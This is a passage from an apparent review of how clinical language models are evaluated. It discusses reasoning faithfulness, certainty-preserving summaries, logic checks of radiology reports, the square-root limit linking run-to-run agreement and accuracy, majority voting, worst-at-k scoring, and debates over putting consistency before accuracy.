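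Two models can also choose different reasons that are both sound. If ten facts support a diagnosis and each model lists five of them at random, the average overlap is about 0.35. Different reasons can support an answer more strongly than shared ones. Two doctors who suspect embolism, one because of the surgery and the other because of the heart tracing, support each other more than two who both rely on the surgery. But Bolla and colleagues argue that agreement between models corroborates an answer only if the reasons agree too. Low overlap is a reason to have a clinician read both lists, because overlap doesn't show whether the reasons are sound.

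### Explanations that miss a change in the case

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the researchers edited questions and read the models' new explanations. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose explanations they could read, 73% of such edits neither appeared in the explanation nor changed the answer.

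Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, but it didn't show whether the model had considered the edit or missed it, so Xu and colleagues also checked the explanation. That check isn't conclusive, because a careful doctor might notice that a patient is 70 instead of 40, decide that it makes no difference and not mention it.

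Their other tests avoid this difficulty. When they deleted or altered steps in the written reasoning and had the model continue from there, accuracy barely changed in most of the 14 models. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative because it doesn't determine the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did determine the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful, because a doctor who reads "embolism, because of surgery six days ago" can check the surgery and judge the argument, whatever produced the diagnosis. Most of the models were small, and all the questions were multiple choice, so a model may have recognised the answer without working through the case.

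### A rubric for the written reasoning

If researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, they can at least score its explanation properly. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) covers only what a response shows, which it calls expressed clinical reasoning. The rubric has seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, temporal reasoning, uncertainty, safety and communication. Raters score the parts of each domain from 1 to 5, with a written description for most scores.

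One part covers how the model revises its diagnosis when new evidence arrives. The table applies this part to the breathless patient after a CT scan shows no clot.

| Score | Description in the rubric, shortened | Invented response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No revision, or revision in the wrong direction | Still puts embolism first and recommends full anticoagulation |
| 2 | Substantial overreaction or underreaction | Calls embolism slightly less likely |
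| 3 | Right direction, but neglects prior plausibility or the strength of the evidence | Drops embolism and puts a very rare lung disease first |
| 5 | Weighs prior plausibility and the new evidence in proportion | Moves embolism far down and puts pneumonia first because of the fever |

This part applies only when a case reveals information in stages. Raters judge the response on the information available at the time, so a model that listed embolism first before the scan isn't marked down if the patient turns out to have pneumonia. A separate flag records safety-critical errors, and good scores elsewhere can't offset them, as they could in a rubric that only adds up points.

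Models are known to have trouble revising a diagnosis by the right amount. Jiang and colleagues' review cites a test of ten models on 750 questions about how far a new finding should shift a hypothesis. The models chose the largest shifts too often and rarely answered that a finding made no difference.

Nobody has yet tested whether clinicians using the new rubric agree on the scores. Whether an explanation scores 4 or 5 often depends on whether an omission is minor, and raters of radiology reports disagreed on that kind of judgement. Jiang and colleagues also say that a score is not evidence of the model's internal process. The model that relied on the risk-assessment form could still score 5 for a well-argued explanation about surgery.

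### Checking conclusions against findings

Singh and colleagues checked the logic of chest X-ray reports by comparing each report's findings section, which describes the images, with its impression, which states the diagnosis.

A language model first turns each finding into a true or false statement. A second set of statements holds clinical rules, which GPT-5.2 drafted from guidelines and clinicians corrected. A logic solver then looks for a way in which the findings and the rules are true but the diagnosis is false. If there is none, the diagnosis follows:

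findings ∧ rules ∧ not(diagnosis) is impossible

The symbol ∧ means "and". With the rule "a filling defect in a lung artery means embolism", the check has four possible results.

| Findings | Impression | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filling defect | Embolism | Supported |
| No filling defect | Embolism | Unsupported |
| Filling defect | No mention of embolism | Missed |
| No filling defect | No mention of embolism | Correctly excluded |

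The check needs no reference report, so a hospital could run it on every draft. It can also reveal omissions. Qwen3-VL-8B's stated diagnoses nearly always followed from its findings, but it included only 43% of the diagnoses those findings implied. The paper also reports much higher scores for "soundness" and "completeness". These are hard to interpret because the formula given for soundness is the formula for precision, yet Lingshu-7B had a precision of 0.53 and a soundness of 0.96.

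When Singh and colleagues compared the results with labelled X-rays, the benefit of deleting unsupported diagnoses varied between datasets. For MedGemma-27B, precision rose by 18 percentage points on one dataset while recall fell by 3. On another, precision rose by only 0.2 points and recall fell by 6, which is a poor trade if the lost diagnoses include serious ones.

The method can't check whether the findings match the scan, and it suits only conclusions that follow strictly from rules. Before the scan, nothing in the breathless patient's record proves embolism, so the solver would reject the diagnosis that a good doctor would put first. The criterion in Jiang and colleagues' rubric is instead whether each inference is clinically defensible, because clinical reasoning is usually probabilistic. The program also treats an unclear finding as absent, so a "possible filling defect" counts the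 same as a clear scan.

### Keeping "possible" and "probable"

Clinicians use words such as "possible" to show how strong the evidence is. If a radiologist writes "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" and a model summarizes this as "pulmonary embolism", the next doctor may treat a clot that nobody has confirmed.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 1,200 hospital documents and used a program to extract 9,184 pairs of a condition and the phrase expressing its certainty. They sorted the phrases into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, unresolved, and something to check for. Three models then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient.

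| | Ordinary instructions | Told to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions still mentioned | 33–55% | 37–68% |
| Of those, same level of certainty | 34–46% | 43–63% |
| Of those, now stated as definite | 38–45% | 24–40% |

*Ranges across the three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and both tasks.*

Most of the errors made statements more certain. Models made a statement more tentative in about 2% of cases or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 78% of the hedges correctly when asked directly, but it often didn't carry them over into its own text. BERTScore was around 82% under all conditions, so it didn't reflect the problem.

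The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the results. Two reviewers checked a sample of pairs and found that the program had extracted 82% correctly. If the program also relied on its list of phrases to read the models' output, it would have missed a plain-language hedge such as "we don't yet know whether you have a clot". That could partly explain why the rewrites for patients scored worse than the summaries. Leaving out a condition can also be reasonable in a short summary.

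The benchmark checks whether the model preserves the original writer's certainty, not whether that certainty was justified. A summary that repeats "probable embolism" gets full marks even if the evidence pointed to pneumonia. Du and colleagues haven't yet tested whether clinicians make different decisions after reading the altered text.

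## How consistency and accuracy limit each other

If ten runs on the breathless patient give three different diagnoses, some runs must be wrong, because only one diagnosis is correct. Disagreement between runs therefore limits how accurate a model can be whenever a question has one right answer.

### Why low agreement rules out high accuracy

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. Two runs are then both right with probability p². Right answers always match, and wrong answers may match too, so two runs agree with probability at least p². If the breathless patient has an embolism and the model gives that diagnosis with probability 0.7, two runs are both right 49% of the time. The model also diagnoses pneumonia on both runs 4% of the time and heart failure on both runs 1% of the time, so the two runs agree 54% of the time.

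Across many questions p varies, but the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, average 0.7, and their squares average 0.53, which is more than 0.7² = 0.49. So if P is a model's average accuracy and A is its average pairwise agreement,

A ≥ P², and therefore P ≤ √A

| Average pairwise agreement | Highest possible accuracy |
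|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 98% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% |

The lowest possible accuracy is 0% in every row. A model with 95% accuracy must have at least 90% agreement, but a model with perfect agreement can have any accuracy.

A hospital can use this limit before it has any reference answers. If the hospital needs 95% accuracy and only 80% of pairs of runs agree, it can reject the model without doing any CT scans. It would learn almost nothing about accuracy from 99% agreement, however.

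Models usually fall well short of the limit. To reach it, a model would have to be equally likely to be right on every question and never give the same wrong answer twice. Of the two models with 70% accuracy on 100 patients, the one that always gives the same answers has 100% agreement. The one that is right 70% of the time on each patient has between 49% agreement, if its wrong answers never match, and 58%, if they always do.

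The limit applies to a model's underlying probabilities, so accuracy measured in a small sample can slightly exceed it. In the ten runs that split 7–2–1, accuracy is 70% and pairwise agreement is 48.9%, whose square root is 69.9%. Correct answers that are worded differently must also count as matching, or the calculated limit will be too low.

The share of runs that give the most common answer sets a simpler limit on accuracy. The right answer can't occur more often than the most common answer, so average accuracy can't exceed the average of that share.

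### When several answers are acceptable

Suppose the doctor asks which anticoagulant tablet to prescribe, and the evaluators accept either apixaban or rivaroxaban but count them as different answers. A model that names each drug on half its runs is always right, but only half of its pairs of runs agree. The formula would limit its accuracy to 71% when it is actually 100%, because the formula holds only if any two right answers match.

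If a question has m acceptable answers, two right answers match least often when the model spreads its runs evenly among them. They then match one time in m, and the limit becomes

P ≤ √(m × A)

When two drugs are both acceptable, a model whose answers agree only 50% of the time can still be 100% accurate. With ten acceptable answers, it can be 100% accurate with only 10% agreement. A differential diagnosis can have dozens of defensible versions and a visit note many more, so low agreement between whole notes reveals almost nothing about their quality.

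Counting clinically equivalent answers as one restores the original limit if all the acceptable answers are equivalent. This condition holds for the two tablets if clinicians regard them as interchangeable, but not for the decision about whether to restart an anticoagulant after a bleeding ulcer, because restarting and waiting are both defensible and lead to different care.

The original limit still applies to single facts within a note. If eight of ten notes put the knee replacement on the left and two put it on the right, at most eight have the correct side.

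### The older rule from measurement theory

Psychologists have a similar rule that the validity of an exam or questionnaire can't exceed the square root of its reliability. Reliability here is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people, and validity is the correlation between a measurement and the outcome it is meant to reflect.

The reasoning treats each score as a stable part plus random noise. Noise has no relation to the outcome, so it only dilutes the correlation:

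Validity = correlation of the stable part with the outcome × √reliability

The correlation on the right is at most 1, so a score with a reliability of 0.81 can have a validity of at most 0.90.

This version suits numerical outputs such as risk estimates, which are rarely exactly right. In the brain-haemorrhage study, repeated confidence ratings from GPT-5.5 Thinking had an agreement of 0.53. If that figure is a reliability in this sense, the ratings could not have correlated above 0.73 with whether the predictions were right. The risk estimates had an agreement of 0.97, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.98, but they predicted the outcome only moderately well.

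The two rules have the same form but apply to different quantities. Validity here is a correlation, which ignores any error that is the same for everyone. If a model put every patient's clot risk 20 percentage points too high, its validity would be unchanged, but doctors who trusted the numbers would order too many scans. Reliability in this sense, like the intraclass correlation, also depends on how much the patients vary. Evaluators therefore can't put an intraclass correlation into the formula for accuracy and agreement.

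### Steady error and noise

A numerical estimate can be wrong because the model's average is off target or because its runs scatter. Statisticians call the distance of the average from the truth bias, which here has nothing to do with prejudice. The spread is the standard deviation between runs, and its square is the variance. The average squared error is

Mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the breathless patient's heart rate is 100 beats per minute, and two models estimate it from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The steady model's estimates average 102 with a spread of 1, while the variable model's average 100 with a spread of 3.

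| | Bias | Spread | Error of one run | Error of the average of nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 2 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1/9 = 4.1 |
| Variable model | 0 | 3 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 9/9 = 1 |

Averaging nine runs of a model divides the variance by nine but leaves the bias unchanged. The steady model is better for a doctor who asks once, the two models tie when the doctor averages two runs, and the variable model is better from three runs on because it has less bias.

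A known bias can also be corrected. If the steady model always reads two beats too high, subtracting two reduces its error to 1 on a single run. But finding the bias requires patients whose true heart rate is known, and one correction works only if the bias is the same for every patient.

Published results often don't show whether a model's errors are systematic or random. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, had five models each read 13 ECGs five times. The best model, ChatGPT-5.3, misestimated heart rate by an average of 15 beats per minute, and the worst, Grok 4.1, by 47. The paper reports how much each model's average error changed from run to run, but not how much the model's estimates for the same ECG varied, so readers can't tell how much error would be removed by averaging repeated estimates.

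### When a majority vote helps

A diagnosis in words can't be averaged, but runs can vote. If a model chooses between two answers and is right with probability p, the chance that at least three of five runs are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

When there are two possible answers and a model is right on 60% of its runs, taking the majority answer from five independent runs raises accuracy to 68%. If the model is right on only 40% of its runs, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. With 25 runs, the results are 85% and 15%. Voting makes the model's most frequent answer come up more often, whether or not it is correct. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common, so voting can help even if the model is right on fewer than half its runs.

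A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half. Its accuracy is 50% with one run and still 50% with a majority vote over five runs, because the gains on the first half cancel out the losses on the second.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method, found that voting improved accuracy on school mathematics problems across models of different sizes. It also found that models were more often right when their answers agreed.

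Clinical results have been weaker. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested voting with eight models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Most models answered each question 20 times. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could cause meaningful harm if a doctor acted on them.

| | Single answer | Majority vote |
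|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Potentially harmful errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |

*Averages over the eight models when they had only the question and its options.*

The single answers came from greedy decoding, so voting had less room to improve on them than on one random sample. The samples also rarely disagreed. Their average stability score was 96.7, where 100 means every sample gives the same option.

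Errors that the model repeated consistently explain much of the result. In 6.9% of cases, the model chose a potentially harmful option with a stability score of at least 80, and these cases made up about three-quarters of the potentially harmful errors that remained after voting. The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. In a larger test with 34 models, between 53% and 97% of the models gave harmful answers to each of the 15 worst questions.

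When Wind and colleagues had different models vote in groups of three, the groups generally did no better than their best member. On average, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. A short explanation written by a clinician helped far more, raising the 34 models' average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cutting harmful errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. But the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so a hospital shouldn't expect gains that large.

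Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined why wrong answers agree so often. They used repeated batches of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to difficult science questions with four options. For each question they estimated the model's probability of choosing each option, then simulated independent answers with those probabilities. The simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in batches whose most common answer was wrong. The model therefore behaved much as if it drew each answer independently from fixed probabilities for that question. Sampling such a model more often only makes its most probable option more certain to be the most common answer, even when that option is wrong.

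Disagreement among a model's answers to the same question can help decide which answers to withhold. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the language model Flan-PaLM answered each medical exam question 41 times. When the researchers withheld answers to the 45% of questions where those attempts agreed least, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, which means more than one in six of the remaining answers was still wrong.

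### What studies of both properties have found

Most models in published studies score far below the highest accuracy their consistency allows. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took a 335-question exam five times. On average, 74.5% of its answers stayed the same from one attempt to the next, which would allow an accuracy of up to 86%, but it scored 60% to 62%.

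Accuracy can be far below the limit set by consistency, even when a model nearly always repeats its answers. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, five models each gave the same answer in all five attempts on 95% to 98% of questions. That consistency would allow an accuracy of about 99%, but the models scored between 48% and 77% on questions about clinical examination.

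When accuracy is far below the limit set by consistency, a more consistent model can easily be less accurate. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) gave small models 200 US medical licensing questions in five prompt styles, including formal wording, simplified wording and a request to act as a physician. The consistency score was the share of styles that gave the most common answer, averaged across questions, so it is also an upper limit on average accuracy.

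| Model | Consistency score | Average accuracy over the five styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 89% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 | 78% | 46% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 70% | 41% |

Gemma 2 was the most consistent of these four models and the least accurate. It gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 questions, but 77 of those answers were wrong, leaving about 39% correct. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was correct about 41% of the time, so for this model, agreement between styles did not indicate that an answer was correct.

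Phi-3 Mini is an example of how accuracy and consistency can improve together. It scored only 26.5% when told to act as a physician, compared with 42.5% to 48% with the other prompt styles. Dropping that instruction would raise its average accuracy to about 45% and probably make it more consistent too.

Larger models can also be consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Yet GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on 48% of questions, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the most common one was right only 52% of the time, barely better than its overall rate of 48%. Across all the models and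 question sets, agreement correlated positively with correctness, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

The ECG study appears to show the opposite of a limit, because its most accurate model was the least consistent.

| Model | Accuracy | Average Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.9% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 0.20 |
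| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 0.73 |

*Averages over six tasks in Stelling and colleagues' study, such as judging whether the rhythm is regular.*

ERNIE 5.0's accuracy of 64.9% requires a pairwise agreement of only 42% (0.649²). Its low kappa is compatible with that much agreement, because kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when one answer dominates, and 11 of the 13 ECGs had a regular rhythm. A model that answered "regular" at random on 90% of runs would be right 78% of the time and agree with itself on 82% of pairs, but its kappa would be 0. ERNIE 5.0 scored 80% on the rhythm question with a kappa of 0.20, so it may have been answering in a similar way. Giving the most common answer to every question would have scored 75.6% overall, higher than any of the models.

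The study used only 13 ECGs, so ERNIE 5.0's lead of 0.3 percentage points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is not meaningful. The difference between ERNIE 5.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 is larger but still uncertain. The study is stronger evidence that kappa and accuracy can diverge than that ERNIE 5.0 is better at reading ECGs.

Shyr and colleagues tested GPT-4 on exam questions using five sets of instructions. Under four of them, repeatability did not differ significantly between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning from symptoms and signs, correctly diagnosed cases had higher internal repeatability. Reproducibility was not significantly associated with accuracy.

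These results don't contradict the limit, because the study's scores don't measure whether two final diagnoses match. The accuracy labels came from an earlier study in which physicians graded GPT-4's answers, so they apparently describe those answers rather than the 100 new runs. The study could easily have missed a true link between matching diagnoses and accuracy.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that more consistent models made more mistakes. They tested consistency by asking ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a question so that "none of the above" became correct, then had to answer it. They also measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they adjusted for exam accuracy, a rise of 0.1 in the consistency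 score, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

The link held when comparing models, but a model's consistency on a topic didn't predict its mistakes on that topic. The evidence therefore comes mainly from comparing ten models, which differ in many other ways. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a model that tends to approve of whatever it has written would also score well on most of these tests. The link weakened considerably when they left out the test of whether a model endorsed an answer it had supported with incomplete reasoning. Their score doesn't measure agreement between repeated runs, so the square-root limit doesn't apply to it.

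### Scores that count every run

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish steady errors from variable ones. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on average. The steady model is always right on 90% of questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. The variable model is right 90% of the time on every question, and whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer.

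| | Steady model | Variable model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 82% |
| All five runs right | 90% | 59% |
| Majority of five runs right | 90% | 99% |
| Share wrong when two runs agree | 10% | 1.2% |

The all-runs-correct rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly on every run. For the variable model, it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For any model with 90% accuracy, the rate over five runs lies between 59% and 90%, depending on how consistently the model gets the same questions wrong.

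The steady model has the better rate, but the variable model does better in the last two rows. A doctor who asks twice and acts only on matching answers would be wrong on one patient in ten with the steady model, and on about one in 80 with the variable model. Evidence from Wind, Ding and their colleagues suggests that many real errors are steady.

Counting a question as solved if any run is right has the opposite problem. In a 2024 test that Stelling and colleagues cite, GPT-4V answered multiple-choice questions about ECGs three times each. It was right all three times on 53% of questions and at least once on 84%. Random guessing among four options would be right at least once in three tries 58% of the time, so the 84% figure makes the model look more accurate than it is.

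Worst-at-k, which HealthBench uses, extends the all-runs-correct idea to answers with scores between 0 and 1. It is the expected score of the worst answer among k answers to the same question. Suppose a model gives ten answers about the breathless patient. Nine score 0.8, and one, which advises waiting at home, scores 0.1. Worst-at-1 is the ordinary average, 0.73. A random draw of five answers includes the dangerous one half the time, so worst-at-5 is the average of 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.45. A draw of all ten always includes it, so worst-at-10 is 0.1.

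*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the score to 60 clinical cases with ten answers each. MedGPT, a medical model, lost about a third of its score between k = 1 and k = 10, while Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost about two-thirds. Claude-3.7 scored below 0.1 at k = 10.

Some of these declines could come from the scoring, because taking the lowest of several scores also picks out the judge's harshest mistakes. If a judge's scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of ten will average about 0.08 below the true score. A model that always scores 0.1 also has the same worst-at-10 as the model in the example, but reporting the ordinary average as well distinguishes the two.

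Accuracy scores also depend on how failed runs are counted. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to extract details such as topic and difficulty from a 60-question medical exam, three times each. The median model got 99.2% of items fully right on the runs it completed, but 66.7% when failed runs counted as zero. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 made no errors on two runs and produced nothing usable on the third. Their all-runs-correct rate would be 0%, because no item was right on all three runs. The task was clerical and the models ran on public websites, so the failure rates don't carry over to clinical software. A hospital would still have to decide how to count a refusal or a timeout.

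Other evaluations report the average along with its spread and the worst result. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues at John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, tested 11 models on 690 deliberately difficult healthcare scenarios in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.051 | 0.53 |
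| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.070 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.068 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.091 | 0.53 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 have nearly the same average score, but Claude Opus 4.1 failed at least one scenario completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest average of the four models, but its worst result is as good as GPT-5's and better than those of the other two. Feier and colleagues argue that the spread and the lowest score are more informative about clinical reliability than the average.

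This spread is between scenarios, not between runs of the same scenario, so it mixes differences in difficulty with random variation. The lowest score may come from a single answer. Running the failed scenario another 20 times would show whether Claude Opus 4.1 always fails it or failed by chance. Developers need to correct the model's knowledge or instructions if it always fails, but a majority vote across repeated runs would probably catch an occasional error.

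## The arguments for and against putting reliability first

A hospital can measure how often a model is right and how often its answers agree across repeated runs, but it still has to decide which test a model must pass first. Developers also have to decide which to improve first. People who put reliability first want a model to give clinically equivalent answers about the same patient before anyone relies on its measured accuracy.

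### What one run per patient can establish

One argument for putting reliability first is that a single run can't establish the accuracy of a model whose answers vary. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, Miao, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked each of five chatbots 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common imbalance of vaginal bacteria, and asked each question only once. Five gynaecologists classed 31 of the 305 answers (10.2%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe. Each chatbot gave between four and nine such answers (6.6% to 14.8%), so a second run could easily reorder them. Miao and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as a stable ranking.

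The study also can't show whether the same tenth of the questions always get an unsafe answer or every question gets one a tenth of the time. A developer could fix the first problem by correcting the advice on a few topics, but that wouldn't fix the second.

*Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* gave each case to each model only once, so that earlier answers would not influence later ones. It acknowledges that it therefore did not measure the variation within each model. Starting a new chat for every run would have prevented most of the influence of earlier answers.

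The argument doesn't hold for average accuracy, though. Suppose a model is 70% accurate and a hospital can mark 1,000 outputs. One run on each of 1,000 patients gives a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, of 1.4 percentage points. Ten runs on each of 100 patients give the same 1.4 points if the model is equally likely to be right about every patient, but 4.6 points if it always gives the same answer about a patient. One run on each of many patients is therefore a sound way to measure average accuracy. The hospital needs repeated runs when it wants to know which patients are at risk, or how bad the worst answer might be.

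Consistency tests can also save a little work on questions with one right answer, because they let a hospital reject some models before it knows any diagnoses. The saving is small because, once a CT scan has settled the breathless patient's diagnosis, the hospital can use the result to mark every candidate model. Rejecting models early would save much more work with visit notes, because clinicians have to read each model's notes separately, but low agreement between notes is weak evidence of poor quality.

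### Whether doctors can learn a tool's habits

Supporters also argue that doctors can learn when to trust a tool only if its behaviour is predictable. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a model with varying outputs may undermine clinicians' trust even if it is accurate on average, though they did not test this with clinicians.

The argument for putting reliability first is plausible. If a model always mistakes embolism for pneumonia after surgery, a doctor who follows up a few such patients could learn to discount that answer. The doctor would need to follow up many more patients to learn the error pattern of a model that makes the mistake at random.

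A study of dental advice shows what doctors could learn and how easily that knowledge goes out of date. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) asked four models 26 yes-or-no questions based on a guideline for preserving the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. Two operators put every question to each model three times a day for three days, with and without the instruction "You are an experienced endodontist" (root canal specialist). Accuracy did not change significantly with the day or the time of day.

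The models made different kinds of errors, however, and the instruction changed them. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely endorsed a rule that did not apply, but with the instruction it more often rejected rules that did. A dentist who knew this could treat its "no" with more caution than its "yes". With the same instruction, DeepSeek-V3 never rejected a valid rule. So what a dentist learns about a model may hold for only one set of instructions. Güngör Us and colleagues also measured stability by whether accuracy stayed the same, which can hide changes when some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

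Experiments with clinicians cast more doubt on the argument, because a predictable error helps only if someone notices it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some saw predictions from a model that was deliberately given a consistent bias, such as predicting pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over.

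| Help given | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The bias followed a simple rule, but it still misled the clinicians, and explanations barely helped. Each clinician saw only nine cases, so they had little chance to learn the pattern. Doctors who use a tool for months might do better, provided they find out which of its answers were wrong.

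Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

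Neither experiment compared consistent advice with advice that changed when the clinician asked again. Both experiments show that clinicians often follow wrong advice, but not whether a second, different answer would have made them reconsider. A trial could test this by giving doctors either one answer about each patient or the answers from two independent runs side by side.

### Why laboratories check precision

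Laboratory testing provides another argument for reliability. For all but the simplest tests, US rules require a clinical laboratory to verify both accuracy and precision (agreement between repeated measurements) before it reports patients' results from a new test. The rules don't require laboratories to verify precision first, but doing so makes practical sense because, as with the heart-rate estimates, a technician can subtract a steady error but not random scatter.

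In *Test Reliability*, an essay on educational testing, Ennis (1999) describes a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too low and a compass that always points in exactly the opposite direction. Both are consistent but inaccurate, and anyone who knew about the errors could correct for them by adding ten pounds or going the opposite way.

A diagnosis in words can't be corrected this way. If a model answers "pneumonia" for patients with pneumonia and also for some with embolism, a doctor can't recover the right answer without knowing which patients have which disease, and that is what the doctor asked the model. The laboratory argument therefore applies to risk estimates and measurements, but not to most of the text that clinical language models write.

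### What goes wrong when consistency comes first

One argument against putting reliability first is that a consistent model can repeat the same error, so a doctor can't catch it by asking again. If 50 hospitals use that model, all of them will make the same mistake, which their doctors would be unlikely to do on their own.

Supporters can reply that a user notices inconsistent answers only by asking more than once, which a doctor on a busy ward usually doesn't do. They can add that a consistent error is easier for a developer to reproduce, and that correcting it once corrects it everywhere. Both replies have some force, but the second assumes that the developer has already found the error, which requires testing the model's accuracy.

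Consistency can also be mistaken for trustworthiness. Ennis argues that when specialists call a test "reliable", they mean consistent, but the public takes it to mean trustworthy. He says consistency scores are often above 0.9, while a test's correlations with readily available outside criteria are about 0.2 to 0.4, so test makers have a motive to advertise the higher number. A company selling a clinical model could do the same. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* found that the models it tested were far more consistent than accurate on questions about clinical examination.

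Ennis proposes replacing "reliability" with "consistency" in reports on tests. That change would also help buyers of clinical software, but a doctor who sees the same answer three times may still wrongly conclude that the answer is correct.

Making answers consistent can also hide real uncertainty, as greedy decoding does when the question allows only one diagnosis. But a model can express uncertainty consistently. If every run answers "embolism is most likely, but pneumonia is possible, and a scan would settle it", the doctor gets the same answer each time, including the doubt. The risk is in choosing an output format that leaves no room for doubt because it makes agreement easier to achieve.

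Finally, a useless model could pass the reliability test. A model that answered every question about breathlessness with "discuss this patient with a senior doctor" would have perfect repeatability and reproducibility. In an earlier comparison of four small models, Gemma 2 was the most consistent but the least accurate. Defenders can reply that a useless model would fail the next test, and that reliability is meant to be necessary, not sufficient. That reply works for a hospital choosing among finished models, but less well for developers, who tend to improve whatever their models are tested on first.

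Ennis describes a similar problem in educational testing. Test makers can raise a common consistency score by removing questions that correlate poorly with the rest, but this pushes the test towards measuring one narrow skill. He reports that this created pressure to drop parts of critical thinking, or the whole subject. A developer could likewise make notes more consistent by leaving out the unusual details that differ between runs, which may be the most important ones.

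One remedy is for the initial consistency test to include changes that should alter the answer, such as a clear scan. The model that always refers the case to a senior doctor would then fail. But clinicians would have to decide what the new answer should be, which already involves judging correctness. A consistency test that uses no medical knowledge will always pass a model that only ever gives one useless answer.

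### Moss and the dispute over disagreement

All of these arguments assume that disagreement is a fault. Educational researchers have long disputed this. Traditional measurement theory holds that a test can't be valid, meaning that its results can't justify the conclusions people draw from them, unless markers score it consistently. In 1994 the education researcher Pamela Moss challenged this in *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?*

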